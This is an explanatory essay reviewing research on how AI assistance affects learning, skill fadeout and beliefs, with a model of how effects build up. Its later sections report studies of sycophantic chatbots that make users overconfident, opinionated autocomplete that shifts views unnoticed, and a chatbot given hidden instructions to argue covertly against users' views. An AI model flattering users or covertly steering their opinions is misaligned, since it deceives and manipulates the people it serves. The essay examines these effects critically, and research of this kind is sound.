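All the pupils then sat an exam without help. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports that the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than pupils who had never had AI, while the safeguards in GPT Tutor largely prevented this loss. Because the pupils didn't choose which program they got, this is much better evidence than the contrast within Liu's AI group, and it shows that the design of the help can matter. The GPT Tutor group did more than twice as well as the pupils without AI during practice but apparently had no clear advantage over them in the exam, so the study doesn't show that hints beat ordinary practice.

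In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library and randomly assigned who could use an AI assistant. The AI group scored 17% lower on a quiz taken without AI, according to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), and did not finish the learning task significantly faster. The quiz difference was 0.74 SD, but the trial was too small to estimate it precisely. If the two groups were about equal in size, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.3 SD. Developers who delegated the work to the AI scored lowest, but they chose how to use it, so delegating may not have caused their lower scores.

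Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, instead varied how many points people lost for asking for help. They gave 124 adults puzzles that involved putting six objects in the right order. During 20 minutes of practice, one group had no AI. The other two could ask a simulated AI for the position of one object at a time, losing either 0.1 or 0.18 of a point per request, where a solved puzzle earned one point. Afterwards, all three groups placed about the same number of objects correctly without help. The group that had lost 0.1 of a point per request took longest over each puzzle, at 112 seconds, compared with 92 for the group that had practised without AI and 87 for the group that had lost 0.18.

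This is mostly a null result, though people were slower if help had been easy to get. Wu and colleagues put more emphasis on their finding that people who had asked for help did worse afterwards than people who hadn't. But 33 of the 82 people with access to help never asked for it, so this comparison again mixes the effect of using AI with differences between people who choose to use it and people who don't. Their finding that people who spent more time working alone improved more has the same problem.

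Their data do support a warning for employers and teachers that work done with AI can mislead them about how well someone will do without it. When Wu and colleagues used each person's performance during practice to predict their performance without AI, the predictions were too high for people who had used AI and too low for those who hadn't. Ruth's manager would make the same error by judging her ability to write without AI from her sent emails.

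### Gains that lasted a week

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI access improved learning. In it, 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. Half of the computer labs allowed AI and half forbade it, with supervisors watching. All the students then took a short test without AI. About a week later they came back for a longer test and another essay, again without AI.

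Students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 SD) higher on the first test and 3.9 points (0.21 SD) higher a week later. Each gain amounts to less than half a question. Graders also rated their second essays 0.24 SD better. These are intention-to-treat effects, which compare the groups as assigned, whether or not students used AI. About 30% of the students who were allowed AI didn't use it, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

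Cheating may explain part of the first result. In the July 2026 version of the paper, Contractor and Reyes report that about 5% of the students without AI broke the rules on the first test, and that AI access raised that share by nearly 13 percentage points. They estimate that cheating could account for up to a third of the immediate gain. The gain a week later is harder to explain by cheating. Few students in either group had read about the topic between the two tests.

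Contractor and Reyes also used a language model to classify the AI users from their chat logs. Students who used AI as a tutor kept their gains, while those who had it write for them did not. This fits the idea that answers are worse than hints, but the classification looks unstable. In July, 32% of AI users were classed as having AI do the work. In October, only 9% were, with many more in a mixed group. That 9% is about seven students, too few to establish that their gains faded. Students also chose how to use AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

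Students judged AI's effects poorly. Those with AI did better on the test but rated their knowledge no higher than those without it did. Those without AI guessed that it would have raised their score on the second test by 25 percentage points, about five times the effect that Contractor and Reyes estimated in July.

*ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (Barcaui, 2025) reports the opposite result after a longer delay. Barcaui randomly assigned 120 undergraduates to study the topic of AI with or without ChatGPT. In a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group averaged 57.5% and the others 68.5%, according to ProPakistani (2026). The ChatGPT group may have learned less in the first place, or they may have forgotten more. The evidence doesn't support ProPakistani's warning of "permanent memory loss", because one test after six weeks can't show that a loss is permanent. The scores also don't show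 that students lost knowledge they had before the trial.

### Why the results point in opposite directions

Contractor and Reyes found a gain and Liu and colleagues found a loss, but both could be right, because AI took over different parts of the work. In Liu and colleagues' study, people let AI do exactly the kind of fraction problems they would be tested on. In Contractor and Reyes's Middlebury study, AI took over some of the writing, while the test covered facts and concepts. A student who has ChatGPT draft a paragraph on gene editing misses some practice at drafting, but can still read about gene editing.

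Both groups at Middlebury spent about the same time on the assignment, but students with AI spent a smaller share of it writing and a larger share reading and searching for information. They also enjoyed the work more. A week later they wrote better essays despite having practised less, perhaps because they had more to say. But doing less of the writing for one essay is unlikely to harm a student who has written hundreds, and the experiment doesn't show what would happen to someone who stopped drafting altogether.

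The gain also depended on students having no other use for the time they saved. They were in a computer lab for an hour, while Liu's participants were at their own computers and earned the same whether they lingered over a problem or moved on. Contractor and Reyes accept that students outside the lab often use AI to finish sooner, and that this could cancel the benefit. They cite Strömberg and colleagues (2026), who found that AI raised homework scores but lowered exam results, mostly among students who did their homework suspiciously quickly and well.

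Incentives may also have mattered. Middlebury students earned lottery tickets for right answers, while Liu's participants got no such reward. If AI mainly makes people less willing to try, a small reward might remove much of the difference, but if it mainly displaces practice, a reward on test day would come too late to help. Researchers could separate these explanations by offering a random half of each group a reward for the final test.

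What the comparison group does can change the result as much as what the AI does. A chatbot will look better compared with no help than with a good worked example. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes a 2024 experiment with 274 people. Those who received maths help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, while those who received no help improved by about 2%. ChatGPT's help had no statistically significant advantage over help written by human tutors. Liu's control group also had help, since it saw the correct solution after every mistake.

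Other trials have found that AI improves people's work without changing how much they learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a study of 117 people by Fan and colleagues (2025), in which ChatGPT improved essays but made no detectable difference to how much people learned or could apply elsewhere. People with ChatGPT also checked their own progress less, which did no visible harm in this trial but might matter over a longer period.

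In their July version, Contractor and Reyes compare their own results with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments. The average was a gain of 0.18 SD. Losses often came from trials in which AI could do the practice for the learner, such as the one with GPT Base, where Contractor and Reyes put the loss at 0.19 SD. Gains often came from AI designed to act as a coach. The average usefully corrects the impression that AI always harms learning, but it depends heavily on which designs researchers tested. Many of the experiments used purpose-built tutors, whereas Ruth's employer gave her an ordinary chatbot that writes the whole email.

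### Studies with repeated sessions

All the trials described so far tested people after a short period of practice. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for a month, with three sessions two weeks apart. In each session, participants judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed the same items with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items without the chatbot.

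The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points while people were using it. On the new items that followed, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because people missed more of the fakes. An earlier abstract focused on this drop and concluded that AI "ultimately degrades long-term misinformation detection abilities". The paper's title claims only that the conversations built no lasting skill, which is closer to what the evidence supports.

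The March 2026 version still reports the fall of 15.3 points, but it also reports people's accuracy at the start of each session, before they talked to the chatbot. That starting accuracy had fallen by 6.8 points by the end of the month, which was not statistically significant. It is the better measure of a lasting effect, because participants began the second and third sessions after two weeks without the study's chatbot. The clear decline was in judgements people made within minutes of a conversation. They may have been less alert just after the chatbot had done the checking, and then recovered by the next session.

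Even the larger fall may have had nothing to do with AI, because every participant used the chatbot and there was no comparison group. Rani and colleagues list this among their limitations. People could have got worse because they were bored by the third session or happened to get harder fakes, and the chatbot might even have slowed the decline. The study also lost 38 of its original 105 participants, because 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks.

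MIT Media Lab's public summary, *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?*, takes the study as a sign that chatbots should guide people with questions instead of giving them the answer. Participants did tend to spot more fakes on their own after conversations in which the chatbot asked guiding questions, but this link was barely statistically significant. The researchers had sorted the conversations into 21 possible strategies, and with that many to compare, one or two could easily reach significance by chance. The idea is reasonable, but the Turkish trial supports it better than this study does.

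In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 people write essays over three sessions, with one group using ChatGPT, one using a search engine and one using neither, and recorded their brain activity with scalp sensors (EEG). Activity in different parts of the brain was less closely coordinated in the ChatGPT group, who also had more trouble quoting from essays they had just submitted. In a fourth session, people who had been using ChatGPT wrote without it, and people who had used neither tool wrote with ChatGPT.

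Brain recordings made while someone uses ChatGPT show what the person is doing at the time. Copying and editing a draft is a different task from composing one, so different brain activity is expected and doesn't show a loss of ability. The fourth session did test what happens when ChatGPT is taken away, but only 18 people came back for it, and about half of them were switching from writing alone to using ChatGPT. Those who lost ChatGPT were writing unaided for the first time in the study, while the people who had written alone had already practiced for three sessions, which could explain any difference. EEG also allows a very large number of comparisons, so chance findings are likely in such a small group. A popular account, *Your brain and ChatGPT*, says the study shows that early and constant use of ChatGPT "can atrophy core reasoning skills". The study can't show this, because atrophy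 means losing an ability over time, and a difference in brain activity while writing doesn't measure ability.

### From minutes to years

The short trials show that AI can change how well people do without it, for better or worse, but we can't infer from them how large the change will be after years of use. If the loss in Liu's second experiment repeated in full at every session, 200 sessions would lower a person's score by 40 standard deviations, which is impossible. Multiplying the gain from Middlebury in the same way would produce an equally absurd improvement. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether their effect lasts even a few hours, or whether it grows or shrinks with daily use.

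How long the effect lasts depends on what caused it. If people in the AI group did worse because they missed ten minutes of practice, they could probably catch up with another ten minutes. Someone who misses that practice every day for three years may never catch up, or may find the skill easy to pick up when they need it. If the cause was a dip in effort just after losing the AI, the effect might disappear by the fourth or fifth problem, but Liu's test stopped after three.

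People who already know a skill well, as Ruth did, may lose little by using it less, or may lose the skill so slowly that only a long study would detect the decline. The trials with students and fractions can't settle this. Studies of doctors whose hospitals introduced AI come closer, though they have their own problems, which a later section covers.

A long study could still borrow much from the short ones. It could give Ruth's colleagues a withdrawal test every few months, with a reward for doing well and enough problems to show whether they recover after the first few. It would need to record whether they ask the AI for a finished email or for comments on their own draft, and what they do with the time they save. It would also need to randomly assign them different amounts of AI use.

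## Do the effects build up or fade?

Whether small effects of AI add up over three years depends on how much of each effect remains when the next one occurs. Suppose a morning's work with AI makes Ruth slightly worse at writing alone. If she fully recovers by the next morning, she is no worse off after 700 such mornings than after one, but if she never recovers, even a tiny daily loss becomes serious.

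Few AI researchers have retested people months after an experiment, but education researchers have done so for decades, mostly after programmes intended to help. They usually find that the difference between treated and untreated people shrinks once the programme ends, a pattern called fadeout.

### Fadeout in education

The preschool maths course Building Blocks is a typical case. Researchers randomly chose which of 30 schools in poor areas of Buffalo and Boston would teach it. At the end of the year, children who had taken the course were 0.63 SD ahead of the others in maths, a large effect. Two years later about 40% of that lead was left, and by fourth grade, when the children were nine or ten, it had almost disappeared (Bailey, Duncan and colleagues, *Persistence and Fade-Out of Educational-Intervention Effects*, 2020).

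An earlier review, *Persistence and Fadeout in the Impacts of Child and Adolescent Interventions* (Bailey, Duncan and colleagues, 2017), averaged the results of 67 evaluations of early education. Children were 0.23 SD ahead when the programmes ended, 0.10 SD ahead up to a year later, and about 0.05 SD ahead a year or two after that. Only about a third of the evaluations followed children after the programme ended, so the later averages come from fewer programmes, which may not be typical.

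Fadeout also occurs in programmes for older children. In *How General is Educational Intervention Fadeout?*, Watts, Hart and Bailey examined 87 randomised trials with children of different ages and found fadeout after most programmes. The programmes' main features explained little of why some effects lasted longer than others. If specialists can't predict from a description of a reading course how long its benefits will last, nobody should expect to predict how long a chatbot's effects will last, so researchers will have to measure this.

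Hart, Bailey and colleagues found in *Fadeout and Persistence of Intervention Impacts on Social-Emotional and Cognitive Skills* that larger effects tended to fade more. Chance may explain part of this, because an effect inflated by luck will usually look smaller when researchers measure it again.

Some of the fading could also come from the way researchers report test scores. Differences in knowledge between children grow as they get older, so one standard deviation (SD) is a bigger gap in eighth grade than in kindergarten. A child who keeps the same lead in knowledge will therefore be fewer SDs ahead each year. Cascio and Staiger (2012), in *Knowledge, Tests, and Fadeout in Educational Interventions*, estimate that the variance of knowledge grows by 37% to 56% between the end of kindergarten and the end of high school. By their calculation, the effect of a small kindergarten class would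 look 12% to 17% smaller by eighth grade even if the children kept everything they had gained. Actual effects often fall by more than half within a few years, so most of the fading must have another cause.

Adults' abilities probably spread out much more slowly than children's, but AI might spread them out if some people learn from it while others stop practising. A study of Ruth and her colleagues could avoid the problem by dividing every year's results by the first year's standard deviation.

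Tests can also exaggerate the effect at the start. A course that drills students on the kind of question in the final test will look more effective than it is, and its advantage will vanish when they take a different test. Bailey and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which effects were about twice as large on tests designed by the experimenters as on independent tests. Most of the short AI trials used the researchers' own tests, given within minutes of the practice. But education researchers have also seen fadeout on broad tests that nobody had taught to, so inflated early results can't fully explain it either.

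### Benefits that appear later

Gains in test scores can fade while other benefits appear. The best-known case is the Perry Preschool, a small programme for disadvantaged children in Michigan in the 1960s. It raised their IQ by 0.75 SD at age five, but by age eight the gain was a negligible 0.08 SD. As adults, participants earned more and committed fewer crimes than the comparison group. Similarly, at least three-quarters of a good teacher's effect on test scores fades within a year, yet the economist Raj Chetty and his colleagues found that pupils of better teachers went further in education. Other economists dispute that result.

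A temporary gain can have lasting consequences if it comes at the right moment. Bailey and colleagues give the example of coaching for a college entrance exam. The student soon forgets the coaching, but by then she is at a better college, which leads to a better job.

Researchers have since become more cautious about such stories. Members of the same research group say in *Why Do Most Education Interventions Fade Out Over Time?* (Education Next) that the usual account of Perry is oversimplified, because the children stayed ahead on achievement tests even after their IQ advantage had gone. Effects in adulthood also tend to be small, averaging about 0.04 SD in *Childhood Interventions and Life Course Development* (Hart, Bailey and colleagues, 2025). The size of the early gain only weakly predicted the size of the later one.

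A recovered test score therefore doesn't rule out lasting consequences from using AI. Ruth might win a promotion because of her AI-assisted emails and keep the higher salary long after any effect on her own writing has faded. A long study should therefore record people's jobs and pay as well as their test scores. But an average of 0.04 SD gives no reason to assume large hidden consequences whenever a measured effect disappears.

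### Which causes of fadeout apply to AI

People forget what they stop using. One study of Building Blocks attributed about a quarter of the first year's fadeout to children missing questions they had once answered correctly. The same thing should happen to a student who learns about gene editing with a chatbot and then never thinks about it again. Opinions may also fade as people forget the arguments that persuaded them.

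Deskilling is different because the forgetting is itself the harm. Ruth's writing won't recover with time if she keeps giving her drafts to AI. Once she started practising again, she would probably improve quickly, since in memory experiments people relearn a list they once knew well in fewer attempts than they needed to learn it the first time.

Groups can also converge because the comparison group catches up. After the Building Blocks course ended, both groups kept getting better at maths, but the children who had missed it improved faster because they were now learning in school what the others already knew. Some researchers dislike calling this fadeout, since no child has to lose anything and the others catching up sounds like good news. The researchers writing in Education Next disagree, because once the groups are level, the course no longer makes any difference to the children's scores.

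An advantage gained from AI fades if other people would have learned the skill anyway. If a chatbot teaches a new claims handler the terms of a policy in her first week, her colleagues will pick them up within a few months, and her advantage will disappear. Harm can fade in the same way. A graduate who missed writing practice will catch up if a later job forces them to write, but with AI available that may never happen.

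A third explanation is that gains disappear when later surroundings don't support them, for example when a kindergarten teaches counting to children who can already add. The evidence is mixed. One study found that the benefits of Head Start, the US government's preschool programme, lasted better among children who went on to well-funded schools. But in an experiment that randomly assigned pupils to classes every year, the benefit of a good teacher faded just as much when the next teacher was good too.

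Surroundings may matter more with AI because the treatment doesn't end. A preschool course lasts a year, and then every child goes to the same kind of school. If a chatbot changes Ruth's mind about inheritance tax once, her friends and newspaper may soon change it back. But if she asks the chatbot about politics every day, it has become part of her surroundings and may sustain the change.

### When the comparison group starts using AI

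Two groups can also become more alike because the comparison group gets the treatment. Suppose an insurer gives an AI writing tool to half its new employees, and a year later those employees score 9 points lower than the others on an unaided test. The insurer then gives the tool to everyone, and the second half drops 9 points too. The difference between the groups is now zero, which looks the same as fadeout on a graph, even though nobody has recovered and twice as many people have been affected.

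A British programme for young children with weak language skills may have had a milder form of this problem. According to *The Nuffield Early Language Intervention (NELI) programme is associated with lasting improvements*, the children's lead over the comparison group fell from 0.33 SD at the end of the programme to 0.22 SD at follow-up. Both groups improved over that period, but the comparison group improved more. The comparison schools knew from the trial which of their pupils were struggling, and the researchers suggest that the schools may have given those pupils extra help. If so, 0.22 SD understates how much of the benefit lasted.

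Researchers can guard against this by recording how much AI the comparison group uses and by reporting each group's scores separately. The psychologist John Protzko did this for programmes that raised children's IQ. He found that the treated children's scores fell afterwards while the untreated children's didn't rise, which suggests the benefits had not spread to the comparison group. The check works well for IQ because scores are adjusted for age, so an untreated child's score should stay roughly level. But an adult's score on a writing test can change for many other reasons, such as practice at the test.

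### A simple model of build-up

All of this research follows people after a treatment has stopped. Ruth's hasn't, so each week of AI use may add a new effect while the old ones fade. Let x(t) be the total effect on her in week t, d the effect that each week adds, and p the share of the existing effect that survives from one week to the next. Then:

x(t+1) = p·x(t) + d

Starting from zero, the total is d after one week, d + p·d after two, and d + p·d + p²·d after three. After n weeks it is d(1 − pⁿ)/(1 − p). If p is less than 1, pⁿ shrinks towards zero as the weeks go by, and the total levels off at:

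ceiling = d/(1 − p)

The accumulated effect is at its ceiling when the amount that fades each week equals the amount added. Suppose a week of AI use adds 0.01 SD. If 5% of the accumulated effect fades each week, the ceiling is 0.01/0.05, or 0.20 SD. If half fades each week, the ceiling is 0.01/0.5, or 0.02 SD, twice the effect of a single week. The arithmetic is the same for gains and losses.

If even a small share s of each week's effect is permanent, the total effect no longer has a ceiling. The permanent part grows by s·d every week, while the rest levels off as before. The table shows the total effect in SD when each week adds 0.01 SD.

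| How the effect fades | 12 weeks | 1 year | 3 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half fades each week | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 5% fades each week | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| A tenth is permanent, and half of the rest fades each week | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| Nothing fades | 0.12 | 0.52 | 1.56 | 5.20 |

A 12-week trial could easily make the effect with a permanent part look harmless. At that point it is a third the size of the effect that fades by 5% a week, but after ten years it is more than two and a half times as large. Unless the trial were enormous, it also couldn't show whether a permanent part existed, because it would have to tell 0.03 SD from 0.02 SD.

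Short trials are more informative about effects that fade quickly, because those level off within weeks. If half the accumulated effect fades each week, a 12-week trial captures nearly all of the eventual total, but if 5% fades each week, it captures less than half. Researchers could find out how fast an effect fades by taking AI away from some participants at the end of the trial and testing them several times over the following months.

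The model also gives a more realistic forecast than multiplying the result of a single session by the number of sessions. If each session caused the 0.20 SD loss found in Liu and colleagues' second experiment, and half of the accumulated loss faded before the next session, the total would level off at 0.40 SD.

Education researchers already use equations like this. In Cascio and Staiger's model, pupils keep a fixed share of what they have learned since starting school from one year to the next and add new learning to it, but some of what they learn is gone by the following year. Fading at a steady rate fits the education results fairly well. *Timing Matters* reports from a broad meta-analysis that about 45% of the effect on cognitive skills remained after six to twelve months and 18% after one to two years. If 45% remains after nine months, steady fading would leave 0.45 × 0.45, or about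 20%, after eighteen months.

But these results can't show whether effects fade all the way to zero. Bailey and colleagues say this is hard to establish for early maths programmes, where the effect might level off slightly above zero. The difference hardly matters for a course that children take once, but for something people use every week, it determines whether the total effect eventually stops growing or keeps building up.

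In the model, every week adds the same amount, which is unlikely to be exactly true. A second treatment sometimes adds nothing to the first. In Denmark, a preschool programme and home visits by nurses each had lasting effects on how far children went in education, but children who received both did no better than those who received one. AI's effects might stop building up in the same way, for example if Ruth picks up all she is going to of a chatbot's style in the first few months.

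The weekly effect could also grow. If Ruth hands over more of her work as her own writing gets worse, each week adds d plus k times the existing loss, and the ceiling becomes d/(1 − p − k). With 5% fading and a k of 0.03, the ceiling rises from 0.20 to 0.50 SD. With a k of 0.05 or more, there is no ceiling. If she notices the decline and writes more of her own emails, k is negative and the ceiling falls. So a study needs to record whether people change how they use AI as their abilities change.

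### What is left after one conversation with AI

The best measurements of how AI's effects fade come from experiments in which a chatbot tries to change someone's mind. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), British adults talked for an average of nine minutes with a chatbot that argued for one side of a political issue. When the researchers contacted people who had talked to GPT-4o a month later, 36% of the immediate effect remained for one set of chats and 42% for the other.

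In a later experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with human persuaders, including champion debaters (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). They measured participants' opinions again five to ten months after the conversations (median ten). AI had initially moved opinions by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale, and 1.9 points of that shift (about 14%) remained. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

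In one experiment, people gave more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after an AI tried to persuade them than after a professional fundraiser did. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, the earlier conversation no longer had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

In these results, the effect seems to fade more slowly over time. It fell to 40% of its original size after one month and 14% after ten, an average loss of about 11% of what remained in each of the last nine months. If it had kept losing 60% of what remained each month, the original 12.9 points would have shrunk to about a thousandth of a point after ten months, but the researchers found 1.9 points.

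That conclusion rests on a comparison between two experiments that used different models and issues, and the later conversations were longer, typically about 14 minutes. The ten-month follow-up was not part of the original plan, and about a third of the participants didn't come back, although people who had talked to AI were as likely to return as those who had talked to a human. The result is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 3.3 points, or about 3% to 26% of the original effect.

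Fading probably slows over time. The later conversations may instead have made a more lasting impression, but the difference would have to be very large. For steady fading to leave 14% of the effect after ten months, 82% of what remained would have to survive each month, about twice the share measured in 2025. Even the bottom of the confidence interval would require about 71%. Some people answered after only five months, but that explains little, since steady fading at the earlier rate would have left just 1% by then. The two experiments can't show how much fading slows, or whether the remaining 14% is permanent or still shrinking. To find out, researchers would have to question the same people several times.

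An average can also hide differences between people. If one person in seven changed their mind for good and everyone else returned to their old opinion within weeks, the average effect would fall quickly and then level off, as it seems to here. But repeating the conversation would have different consequences than if everyone had kept part of the change. It might persuade a few more people each time, or it might have no further effect because everyone open to lasting persuasion had already changed their mind.

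### Feelings, humility and skills

Increased warmth towards political opponents seems to fade much faster. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) had 1,104 Democrats chat for five minutes with a bot playing a typical Republican or with one that debated cats and dogs. The Republican bot raised their warmth towards Republicans by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. A week later the difference was 1 point and no longer statistically significant.

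Averages suit these data poorly because many participants gave Republicans the lowest possible ratings. A rank-based analysis suggests that 21% of the effect remained, and pooling the results with those of an earlier experiment also suggests that a little remained. If 10% to 20% of the effect remains after each week, the model predicts that repeating the chat weekly would raise warmth to about 11 or 12 points just after each chat, hardly more than a single chat does. This prediction would be too low if fading slows here as well.

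Mahjabin and Baten's *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports an effect on intellectual humility that didn't appear to fade over two weeks. A chatbot asked people questions about the limits of their knowledge, while a comparison group had an unrelated conversation of similar length. Afterwards, the first group rated themselves 0.19 points more humble than the comparison group on a seven-point scale, and the difference was the same two weeks later.

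This is weaker evidence of a lasting effect than it looks. The experiment began with 400 people, too few to measure a change in so small an effect precisely, and the confidence interval is consistent with the gain having shrunk or grown by half. Participants also rated themselves, and someone who has just had a lesson in intellectual humility knows which answers sound humble and may well remember two weeks later. The gain could still be real, since participants had to apply the idea to their own lives instead of just hearing arguments for it, but nobody checked whether they had become more willing to admit a mistake.

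Another two-week follow-up was too imprecise to show whether the effect lasted. Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues (2026), in *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees*, had some participants imagine themselves as refugees in a role-play with a chatbot. Their support for refugees was 7.7 points higher than the comparison group's immediately afterwards and 5.9 points higher two weeks later. The later difference was not statistically significant, and its confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 12 points, so the effect may have vanished or not faded at all.

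None of these follow-ups measured a skill. The closest evidence is the Middlebury experiment, in which the gain from AI shrank from 0.28 to 0.21 SD in a week, but the two tests were different, so the drop doesn't reliably measure fading. We can't infer how skills change from the persuasion results, because people's opinions may drift back as they return to their usual friends and newspapers, whereas Ruth's writing won't return to its old level unless she writes. Researchers would need to estimate p separately for each outcome, and for skills p will depend on what people do after the AI is gone.

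How far repeated conversations could shift a person's opinion depends heavily on how the fading slows. Suppose a chatbot argues for the same policy once a month and moves a person by 10 points each time. If 60% of the accumulated effect fades every month, the total levels off at about 17 points. If fading slows to 11% a month after the first month, as the two Hackenburg experiments together suggest, the total levels off at about 46. If the last 14% of each conversation's effect is permanent, the total keeps rising until the person can't agree any more strongly. All three forecasts assume that every conversation is as persuasive as the first, which is doubtful when the chatbot has already used its best arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would compound the effect, which an eight-week persuasion trial has begun to test.

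## Does repeated AI use change beliefs and values?

Ruth mostly uses her chatbot to draft emails and answer questions, so it doesn't argue openly for a position as the chatbots in the persuasion experiments did. It could still change what she believes. She might adopt its conclusions, write with suggestions that favor one view, or become more confident in her opinions because it keeps agreeing with them.

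### Influence without open persuasion

*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) defines belief offloading as using an outside source to form, maintain or revise a belief. Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot why people exaggerate small insurance claims, and it answers that most of them are short of money rather than habitually dishonest. If she accepts this and acts on it, she may be offloading a belief. The paper treats this as a special case of cognitive offloading, different from storing information such as a phone number because a belief guides what a person does.

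Their definition has three conditions. The belief must depend on what the AI wrote (uptake). Ruth must then reason from it or act on it (formation), for example by letting customers correct a claim before she reports them. It must also last and guide her in other situations (integration), for example if she still handles claims this way a year later. A change in one central belief may spread to related beliefs, so Ruth might become more lenient about shoplifting too.

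The paper is conceptual, with no data, but its conditions suggest what researchers should measure. Uptake is the hardest condition to establish, because Ruth might have formed the same view by talking to a colleague, and people can feel that they made up their own minds when they didn't. The definition applies whether or not the belief is true. The chatbot may be right about exaggerated claims, in which case Ruth now treats her customers more fairly.

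Writing with AI can shift people's opinions even if they reject its suggested text. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some of them with an assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant changed both what people wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards.

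Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, people wrote an essay about standardised testing in schools. Those whose autocomplete favoured testing ended up more supportive of it than those who wrote without autocomplete, by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Reading a list of the AI's arguments had a weaker effect. About 30% of the people with autocomplete accepted none of its suggestions, but their opinions shifted too.

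The second experiment measured opinions weeks in advance and used four topics, including fracking and the death penalty. Opinions again moved towards the AI's side. Most people denied that the AI had influenced them, and neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards reduced the shift.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this might happen. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant's suggestions determined which ideas they saw. Ruth could therefore agree with every sentence in an email and still have considered only one side of the question. All these assistants were designed to favor one side, so the experiments don't measure the effect of ordinary autocomplete, whose bias may be weaker or vary by topic. Williams-Ceci and colleagues also measured only short-term effects.

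Repeated agreement can strengthen a belief without introducing any new idea. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows mathematically that this could happen even to someone who reasons perfectly from the examples they see, if the AI picks examples to fit what they already think. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 50% chance that a garage inflates its repair bills. If it does, all its bills will look high, and if it doesn't, half will. Each high bill she comes across at random should double the odds that the garage is cheating.

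Suppose she asks a chatbot for examples and it picks five bills that fit her suspicion. If she treats them as random, the odds that she is right rise from 1:1 to 32:1, which makes her about 97% sure. But the bills are not evidence, because the chatbot could have found five high ones at an honest garage too. Five bills drawn at random from an honest garage would include at least one ordinary bill 97% of the time, and one would be enough to show that the garage was honest.

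This kind of influence would be easy to miss in a long study, because it pushes each person further towards what they already suspected. The average opinion might stay the same even as everyone became more certain. Researchers would need to measure how confident people are and how far apart their opinions have grown.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people's judgement changes when an AI agrees with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight rounds with an AI that either took their side or didn't. The agreeable AI made people more certain that they were right and less willing to make amends. Each participant had only one conversation, so we don't know how a year of these conversations would affect people.

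### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether small doses of influence add up during everyday use. They built their own chatbot service, with web search and a phone app, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used the service normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups.

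For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people had a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The other 1,738 had the same chatbot without those instructions. At the end, 632 people from this second group had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The hidden instructions allowed the chatbot to bring up basic income only if the conversation already touched on something like jobs, money or taxes, and at most once per conversation, with a sentence or two of argument. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm opinions about it, which should make their views easier to change.

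| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the chatbot's side | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 SD | 0.31 to 0.41 SD |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect was only just statistically significant. It was small partly because people seldom talked about anything relevant. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, only about a third of the group had encountered the topic, so Velez and colleagues added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's app. The share eventually reached 60%.

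Rarity doesn't fully explain the result. About half of the people who answered the final survey had heard the chatbot argue its assigned side. If the effect came entirely from them, it would average 0.068 SD per person, still far below 0.36. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings for the topic heard more than twice as many arguments as those with few openings, but their opinions didn't change any more. A passing remark in a chat about household budgets is probably much less persuasive than a conversation devoted to the subject.

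The tenfold difference between the two effects is also somewhat misleading. The open conversation probably had a larger effect than the covert arguments, but less than ten times as large. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect within minutes, while the effect of the covert arguments had often had days or weeks to fade. If the open conversation's effect faded like that of the political chats in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiment, about 0.14 SD would remain after a month. People could also tell that the open chatbot was trying to persuade them, and some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

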